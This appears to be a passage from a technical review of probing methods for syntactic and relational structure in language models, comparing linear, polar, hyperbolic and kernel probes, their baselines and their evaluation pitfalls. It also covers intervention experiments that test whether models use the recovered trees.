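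The distance loss is different from that of 2024. It no longer asks for particular distances, only for the right order:

$$\mathcal L_s = 1 - \rho\big(\text{predicted distances},\ \text{true distances}\big),$$

averaged over graphs, where $\rho$ is a version of the Spearman correlation that allows gradient training. The true distance is the number of steps on the shortest path. The predicted distances are not squared, but this makes little difference, because squaring does not change their order. Dropping the target values matters more. In a chain such as x > y > z, the distance from x to z now only has to be larger than the other two, so the straight line is no longer an error. The prototypes are also trained parameters instead of averages.

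In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the correlation for "existence", which covers the distances between all pairs of entities, peaked at about 0.80. The correlation for relation type was between about 0.50 and 0.70. Both were highest around layers 12 to 15. Probes on a randomly initialized copy of the model scored close to 0. With trained prototypes but no trained matrix, the correlation for existence was also near chance, and the correlation for relation type was high only for layouts and family trees. In the family trees, first names often reveal gender, which probably helps to tell mothers from fathers.

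The type scores are harder to interpret than they seem. They compare the cosines for all pairs of entities with a true value of 1 for a relation, −1 for its reverse and 0 for an unrelated pair. Take five variables in order of size. Of the 20 ordered pairs, 4 have a true value of 1, 4 have −1 and 12 have 0, because only neighbours in the order count as related. But all five variables lie on one line, so a probe with perfect geometry gives a cosine of 1 or −1 to every pair. Its rank correlation with the true values is just 0.63. For $n$ variables it is

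$$\rho = \sqrt{2/n}.$$

A type score of 0.6 may thus reflect a very good probe, and it should not be compared with an existence score of 0.8.

Both scores fell as the graphs grew, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to the rapidly increasing number of possible graphs. Part of the decline in type scores seems to come from the measure itself, since under its formula even perfect geometry scores 0.82 with three variables and 0.53 with seven. The measure cannot explain the whole decline, because in social roles and metro maps the type score dropped by more than half when the graphs gained only two entities.

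In further tests with altered descriptions, removing the introductory prompt lowered the scores only slightly, and new wording for the relations, such as "leftward of", caused another modest drop. New entity names lowered the scores much more, although they stayed well above the random baseline. The training texts used only 13 names per domain, so the probe had evidently learned something about those names as well as about the relations.

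The scores rose during OLMo-7B's training and with model size in the Pythia family, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A rank of about 32 was enough for most of the accuracy. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Each domain had its own probe, and the directions of their prototypes hardly overlapped, except between layouts and arithmetic order. If the models do use a polar code, they use different directions for different kinds of facts.

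### Steering a model with the prototypes

Diego-Simón and colleagues also looked for signs that the model uses this geometry. For 500 graphs, they asked the Llama model questions such as which variable is immediately greater than y. When the probe made larger errors on relation types, the model tended to give the correct answer a lower score. The probe's distance errors did not correlate with that score.

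They then changed the vectors directly. For a relation's prototype $p$, they computed $v = B^{+}p$, the shortest vector that $B$ maps to $p$, where $B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$. They added a multiple of $v$ to the correct answer's vector, or subtracted it, and let the remaining layers run. In the middle layers, adding it reliably made the correct answer more probable, and subtracting it made the answer less probable.

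This goes beyond the 2024 study, which only read information out. The opposite effects of adding and subtracting the prototype are weak evidence in themselves, because reversing almost any small change to a vector roughly reverses its effect. The consistent improvement from adding the prototype is more informative. But the paper compares only adding and subtracting. Adding a random vector of the same length, or the prototype of a different relation, would show whether the effect is specific to the relation. The experiment also tests only labels and directions, so there is still no evidence that the model uses the distances.

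A prototype is also not necessarily the best direction for steering. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a model may hold the same information in several directions, for example because attention has copied it from one word to another. A probe can read the sum of these directions, while later layers may rely mainly on one.

Other researchers describe relations without using angles between words. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* reviews several such results and extends the question to relations with more than two participants, which a line between two points cannot represent. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a grid indexed by entity and relation. In a text where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, the vector for "Perm" would contain one index for Sean and another for living somewhere. Changing vectors along two directions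 thought to hold these indices affected which attribute the model predicted. The grid and angle accounts are harder to tell apart than they look, because the Polar Probe's label score is itself a difference between two single-word scores.

### Graphs that do not fit in flat space

The 2026 paper names three kinds of structure that a polar code in flat space cannot represent exactly:

- **Relations whose order matters.** A mother's father and a father's mother are different people, but adding the two prototypes leads to the same point in either order.
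- **Many-to-many relations.** Three sisters are all siblings of each other, and no single direction can express this. The probe therefore has no prototype for siblings and uses them only in the distance loss.
- **Networks with their own distances.** Two metro stations can be close on the map but many stops apart.

Diego-Simón and colleagues included family trees and metro maps to see whether the code still holds over short distances. It did to some extent, but type scores for metro maps were lower and peaked in later layers.

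Syntax trees share some of these properties. "Big" and "red" are dependents of the same head with the same relation to it, and the rule for squared distances ignores the order of the labels on a path. The layouts avoid the first problem because the program that generates them never puts two objects on the same square.

Even some layouts that the paper classes as Euclidean do not fit exactly. If five objects form a U, the two at the tips are four steps apart along the stated relations but only two squares apart on the grid. The two at the corners are also two squares apart, but they are only two steps from each other. No probe that reproduces the grid can rank these two pairs correctly. Larger layouts have more room for such detours, which may be another reason the existence scores fall as the graphs grow.

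## Checking whether a higher score means anything

The Poincaré and RBF probes both outscored a linear probe. Yet flat probes with a simple nonlinear step did as well as the Poincaré probe, and a linear probe could have produced every tree that the RBF probe produced. Four checks, roughly in order of cost, help to expose such problems in any variant:

1. Train a linear probe under the same conditions as the variant: the same model, layer, treebank, treatment of punctuation, rank, loss and tree-building step.
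2. Run both probes on vectors or trees that contain no syntax. The variant should not gain anything there.
3. Break the errors down by the length and depth of the arcs.
4. Change the vectors so that the probe's output changes, and see whether the model's predictions change to match.

### The same probe, from 58% to 82%

The published UUAS of linear distance probes in English ranges from 58.0% to 82.5%.

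| Source | UUAS | Model and layer | Treebank | Distance fitted | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | 82.5% | BERT-large, 15 | Penn | squared | 1,024 |
| Limisiewicz and Mareček | 82.3% | BERT-large, 15 | English Web | squared | not given |
| Hewitt and Manning | 79.8% | BERT-base, 7 | Penn | squared | 768 |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (DepProbe's distance matrix) | 78% | multilingual BERT, 6 | English Web | plain | 128 |
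| Chen and colleagues (one matrix for distance and depth) | 73.8% | BERT-base, 7 | Penn | squared | 768 |
| White and colleagues | 58.0% | multilingual BERT, last | Universal Dependencies 2.4 | plain | not given |

The gap of 24.5 points is wider than any variant's gain. The Poincaré probe added at most 4.4 points on BERT, the RBF kernel added 4.8 in English and 8.4 in Tamil, and even the spanning-tree loss of Hall Maudslay and colleagues added 11.1 in English. Comparing the Poincaré probe's 83.7% on BERT-base with White and colleagues' linear baseline would make it look as if curvature adds almost 26 points, and comparing the RBF probe's 62.8% with Hewitt and Manning's 82.5% would make it look as if the kernel lowers the score by about 20 points.

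Some rows are similar enough to suggest which settings matter. The top two use different treebanks and annotation schemes, but their scores differ by only 0.2 points. Moving to the smaller BERT lowers the score by 2.7 points, and making a single matrix fit depth as well as distance lowers it by another 6.0.

The two rows for multilingual BERT are 20 points apart, most likely because DepProbe uses layer 6 and White and colleagues used the last layer. On BERT-base, Chen and colleagues found syntax mainly in the middle layers. The choice between plain and squared distances cannot explain the difference, because both probes fit plain distances. The two experiments also differ in how they split the sentences and may differ in rank, so the layer may not account for all 20 points.

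Most of the settings to match have already changed a published score or made two scores incomparable:

| Setting | What happens if it differs |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | Multilingual BERT scores up to 20 points lower on its last layer than on layer 6 |
| Treebank and split | Sentence length changes, and with it the score of a simple word-to-word chain |
| Punctuation | DepProbe's scores include it, while earlier studies left it out |
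| Rank | The Poincaré probe's advantage is largest at low ranks |
| Loss | A new loss alone changed UUAS by 11.1 points |
| Tasks trained together | Adding depth cost 6.0 points on BERT-base |
| Tree-building step | DirProbe can use depths to correct a link, and a spanning tree cannot |

The baseline cannot always use the same loss as the variant, because a new loss may be what the variant contributes. In that case, the baseline should at least learn from the same information, such as the labels that the Polar Probe uses.

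Scores vary between runs with the same settings because training starts from random numbers. Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe on multilingual BERT from three random starting points, and the standard deviation of UAS in English was 0.31 points. If two probes each vary this much, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.44 points, so a gap of less than about 0.9 points between single runs could easily be due to chance. Pal and Pawar's gain of 0.7 points on the larger BERT is smaller than that, although their probe may vary by a different amount.

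White and colleagues tested significance with 10,000 random permutations of paired results. This kind of test shows whether a gain is likely to hold for other sentences of the same type, but not whether it would hold if the probes were retrained. Checking that requires training both probes several times.

### Three measures of capacity

A variant may also score higher because it can represent more than the linear probe can. Papers usually measure this capacity by the number of trained parameters, but it can also be measured by degrees of freedom (the independent numbers that affect the predictions) or by rank, and the three measures can give different results.

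Take a linear probe of rank $k$ on word vectors with $d$ numbers. It has $dk$ parameters, but rotating all the projected vectors together changes none of the distances. A rotation in $k$ dimensions has $k(k-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, which leaves

$$dk - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

For BERT-base, where $d$ is 768, the formula gives:

| Probe | Trained parameters | Degrees of freedom | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
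| Linear, full rank | 589,824 | 295,296 | 768 |
| Linear, rank 64 | 49,152 | 47,136 | 64 |
| RBF kernel, rank 64 | 49,152 | 47,136 | 64 |
| Poincaré | 53,248 | 47,136 | 64 |
| Orthogonal, one task | 590,592 | 295,296 | up to 768, usually far lower after training |

The orthogonal probe has slightly more parameters than the full-rank linear probe and the same number of degrees of freedom, but its rank after training is usually much lower. The Poincaré probe has 4,096 more parameters than a linear probe of the same rank, but its second matrix is redundant and adds no degrees of freedom.

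None of the three numbers determines which trees a probe can produce. The linear, RBF and Poincaré probes of rank 64 all have 47,136 degrees of freedom, but only the Poincaré probe can produce trees that the linear probe cannot. White and colleagues acknowledge the general problem when they write that their kernel adds no complexity if the number of parameters is a good proxy for complexity.

A probe's form can matter much more than its size. All the probes in the table transform each word vector separately, so any information about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vector. A recurrent layer passes information from word to word, so it could itself compute how the words of a sentence fit together. A GRU, a common type of recurrent layer, would have about 160,000 weights with 64 units on BERT-base, roughly a quarter as many as the full-rank linear probe.

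### When a probe learns to parse

Chen and colleagues showed this by putting a GRU in front of both their flat and Poincaré probes. The table gives UUAS in per cent for probes trained on distance and depth together. ELMo0 vectors encode each word's spelling but not its context.

| Vectors | Flat | Flat with GRU | Poincaré | Poincaré with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 | 20.1 | 68.4 | 19.3 | 74.1 |
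| Word position only | 43.4 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 69.8 | 87.8 | 73.3 | 87.4 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 73.8 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 86.8 |

On ELMo0, the GRU raised UUAS by 48 points for the flat probe and 55 for the Poincaré probe. The share of roots found also rose, from 55.0% to 73.3% for the flat probe and from 56.3% to 86.4% for the Poincaré probe. The vectors were the same as before, so the probes must have learned how to parse from the training trees. Vectors that encode only a word's position gained at most 3.3 points, which makes sense because parsing depends on what the words are.

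Adding the GRU makes the scores much less informative about the language model. On the flat probe, BERT's lead over ELMo0 shrinks from 53.7 points to 10.9 when the GRU is added, even though BERT's own score rises. Layer 1 of ELMo goes from 4.0 points behind BERT to 8.5 points ahead. A researcher who looked only at the higher scores would draw the wrong conclusion about which vectors make syntax easier to read out.

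A variant's gain on contextual vectors should be compared with its gain on vectors without context. If the two gains are equal, the probe has probably become a better parser. The Poincaré probe without a GRU passes this test, since it beats the flat probe on BERT but not on ELMo0, whose vectors carry no context.

Another common control, for probes that classify single words, is to give each word in the vocabulary a random label and test how well the probe memorizes the labels. White and colleagues did not use this control because it works on individual words, while a structural probe has to reconstruct the tree of a whole sentence. Limisiewicz and Mareček's random trees are a closer equivalent, although most of the improvement they found there came from how training proceeded. Random trees reveal memorization, but they would not detect what the GRU learns, because it learns real regularities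 of English, which are useless for predicting random trees.

### DepProbe on randomized networks

Random networks are another control, because they have the architecture of a language model but have learned nothing from text. Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe on two versions of multilingual BERT, one with the trained input embeddings and all later layers randomized, and one with everything randomized. They also trained the probe directly on the input embeddings. The table gives LAS in per cent.

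| Vectors | Arabic | English | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 55.5 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 69.2 |
| Input embeddings | 29.9 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 21.9 | 32.0 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 32.4 |
| Everything random | 25.6 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 22.9 |

Even when all the language model's weights are random, DepProbe gives 58.4% of English words the right label and 37.8% the right head. Random embeddings still give each word piece its own vector, so the probe can learn from its own training that "the" is a determiner. So a LAS of 26% is possible even when the vectors contain no learned knowledge of English.

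Input embeddings are the strongest of the three baselines in all five languages. In English, their LAS is almost exactly half the trained model's. The model's layers add 21.7 points in label accuracy and 28.6 points in UAS.

Heads are harder to recover from the random layers than from the embeddings alone, but label accuracy hardly changes. In English, UAS falls from 45.6% to 41.9%, while label accuracy rises from 65.4% to 66.4%. In Arabic, UAS falls from 43.3% to 31.0%, below the 38.9% for the completely random network. The random layers thus partly obscure the information in the embeddings, so comparing the trained model only with them makes it look better than it should. For a labeled probe, the embeddings are the more useful baseline.

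### Errors by arc length and depth

An overall score can rise even if a variant improves only on easy links. In a 2025 study of the linear structural probe and the Polar Probe, Diego-Simón and colleagues looked for the hard links. They trained the probes on the same sentences, models and layer as in the 2024 Polar Probe experiments, and tested them on natural sentences and on 80,000 sentences generated from a small grammar. The generated sentences let them vary distance, depth and intervening nouns more systematically.

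| Type | Example | Effect of adding material |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves | subject and verb move further apart |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | subject and verb move further apart, with more nouns between them |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | the innermost subject and verb get deeper but stay adjacent |
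| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | the last clause gets deeper, while each subject stays at the same distance from its verb |

The last three types have one to three levels of nesting. Diego-Simón and colleagues checked whether each sentence's spanning tree contained the true link between a subject and its verb.

When adverbs separated the subject from its verb, accuracy fell by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, once the two were three positions apart (two intervening words, if neighbours are one position apart). There was no extra noun, so distance alone was enough to cause the drop. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the linear probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that training on labels and directions makes the Polar Probe rely less on surface cues. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the Polar Probe's overall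 UUAS in 2024 was no higher than the linear probe's.

In natural sentences, long arcs and deep arcs were both harder to recover. For arcs whose head was at depth 10, the probes did about as well as the distances between the raw vectors. Long arcs may also tend to be deep, but length and depth both mattered when a classifier used them together.

The centre-embedded sentences separate depth from linear distance better, because the innermost subject and verb are always adjacent. Accuracy still fell the more deeply the pair was embedded. Untrained distances between the raw vectors did as well as both probes here, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to the adjacency. Such sentences can therefore show that depth causes errors, but they are poorly suited to showing a variant's advantage.

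Within a centre-embedded sentence, the inner links were easier to recover than the outer ones. The inner links are deeper but shorter, so distance seems to matter more than depth. In the right-branching sentences, where distance is constant, accuracy fell with depth but rose again towards the end. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare this with human memory, which tends to be better for the first and last items in a list.

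**Intervening nouns.** With a single prepositional phrase between the subject and verb, the Polar Probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. In "The mouse by the cat moves", it tends to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". A spanning tree cannot contain a cycle, so these two links rule out the correct link between "mouse" and "cat". Diego-Simón and colleagues also found errors in the link between the preposition and its noun. The probe did somewhat better on these sentences with BERT, which uses context from both directions.

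The score leaves out some of these mistakes. A tree that links the verb to both nouns contains the true subject–verb link, so it counts as correct on that link even though the tree is wrong. Someone who tests a new variant on such sentences should report both the accuracy on that link and the share of fully correct trees.

The Polar Probe's distances also depend partly on agreement between subject and verb. The probe found the subject less often when the noun next to the verb had the same number as the subject, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when only the subject agreed with the verb, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". It also made more errors when the verb form was ungrammatical, as in "The mouse by the cat move".

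How surprising the words were to the language model made little difference to the probes' accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deep links. But a surprising real word still has a meaning, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found a large drop in accuracy with invented words, so this result cannot replace a test like theirs.

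Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest four possible causes for the weaknesses, each of which would need a different remedy. The first is that most links in the training data join neighbouring words. Training the same linear probe on more long and deep links would test this. If its accuracy on new sentences recovered, the vectors would contain the missing links in linear form.

The second possible cause is that language models encode syntax nonlinearly, in which case any linear probe will distort it. The Poincaré probe's better results on long arcs in BERT fit this explanation. One test would be to train linear and nonlinear probes with the same loss and compare them at each arc length. If the nonlinear probe's advantage grew with arc length but did not appear on vectors without context, that would be good evidence for nonlinear encoding.

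Third, the language model may represent some structures incorrectly, in which case a better probe should not find the right tree. One way to check is to test the model's behavior on the same sentences. If it assigns a much higher probability to the correct verb form after "The mouse by the cats" but the probe links the verb to "cats", the probe may have missed something that the model represents. This is not proof, because the model could be using a simpler cue than the tree.

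The fourth is the lack of a suitable prompt. How language models handle nested sentences depends on the preceding text, and the probes were run on each sentence without a specially designed introduction. Adding one might produce vectors with more syntactic information. If so, two probing studies would also need to use the same prompt for their scores to be comparable.

### Testing whether the model uses the tree

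A probe that passes all of these checks shows that the vectors contain syntactic information. The model may still not use that information, so Tucker and colleagues changed BERT's vectors to fit a different tree and checked whether its predictions changed too.

Eisape and colleagues did this in 2022 with GPT-2 and its larger version, GPT2-XL. They used sentences that begin like "Even though the band left the party". Here "the party" can be the object of "left" or the start of a new clause, such as "the party went on".

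For each sentence, they chose the parsing step $a$ that leads to one of the two readings and repeatedly adjusted the word vectors:

$$\hat h = h + \varepsilon\,\nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(a\mid h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ is the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises the probe's probability for that step the most, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change. If GPT-2 uses the information the probe found, adjusting $h$ towards the second reading should make "went on" more probable. Eisape and colleagues also tested continuations that fit both readings or neither, to see whether the change affected only the choice between the two readings.

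They compared their distance-based probe and their small neural network with a third probe, which uses attention over all the words so far and does not keep an explicit record of the partial tree. Only changes made with the small network had the predicted effect on both readings, across several layers of both models.

The effect was strongest in layer 2 of the smaller GPT-2, where the continuation that fits the second reading became much more probable. The paper gives the increase as both about eightfold and 3 nats, which is inconsistent because 3 nats is a factor of about 20 and a factor of 8 is 3 bits. Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as generally small in absolute terms. The effects on continuations that fit both readings or neither were harder to interpret, so the changes may have altered more than the choice of reading.

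The distance-based probe's failure is not strong evidence that GPT-2 doesn't use the linear subspace, because that probe also parsed less accurately and its gradients may have been a poor guide. Tucker and colleagues had found that changes made with a linear distance probe shifted BERT's predictions in the right direction, though weakly. The outcome can also depend on how the probe was trained. For the intervention, Eisape and colleagues used separate versions of the probes, trained on vectors with 40% of their entries randomly set to zero, because this improved the results.

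A fair comparison between a variant and the linear probe would use each to change the same vectors by the same total length, with random changes of that length as a control. The experiment that steered a Llama model with polar prototypes had no such control.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* includes random controls and starts from the model instead of a probe. It argues that the 2022 probe assumes a specific parsing mechanism that the language model is unlikely to use, so it uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It searches for the features in Pythia-70m, a small language model, that most affect how the model continues sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma comes next, "the bill" is the object of "signed", but if "was" comes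 next, "the bill" begins a new clause.

Many of the features in the early layers respond to single words, such as "the". Some in the later layers respond to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. In sentences of this type, turning on subject features, turning off object features and adjusting clause-end features reversed the model's preference from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect.

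The paper also connects these features to a probe. The network version of the 2022 probe, trained on the same model, gave some probability to both readings, and the features behind its output were the same ones that influenced the model's predictions. This is better evidence than a high UUAS that a probe has found something the model uses. However, the probe is nonlinear, the model is very small, and the features do not explain all of the model's behaviour. On a measure where 1 means that the selected features reproduce the full model's preference, they scored 3.48 for this type of sentence and 0.20 for another.

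The model may also use syntax for one task but not another. In the same paper, the larger Gemma-2-2B answered questions about completed sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". It was right 83.3% of the time for one type of sentence and 70.9% for the other. But the features behind its answers had almost nothing in common with those behind its next-word predictions, and changing the syntactic features had little effect on the answers. Tucker and colleagues had seen something similar in a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering.
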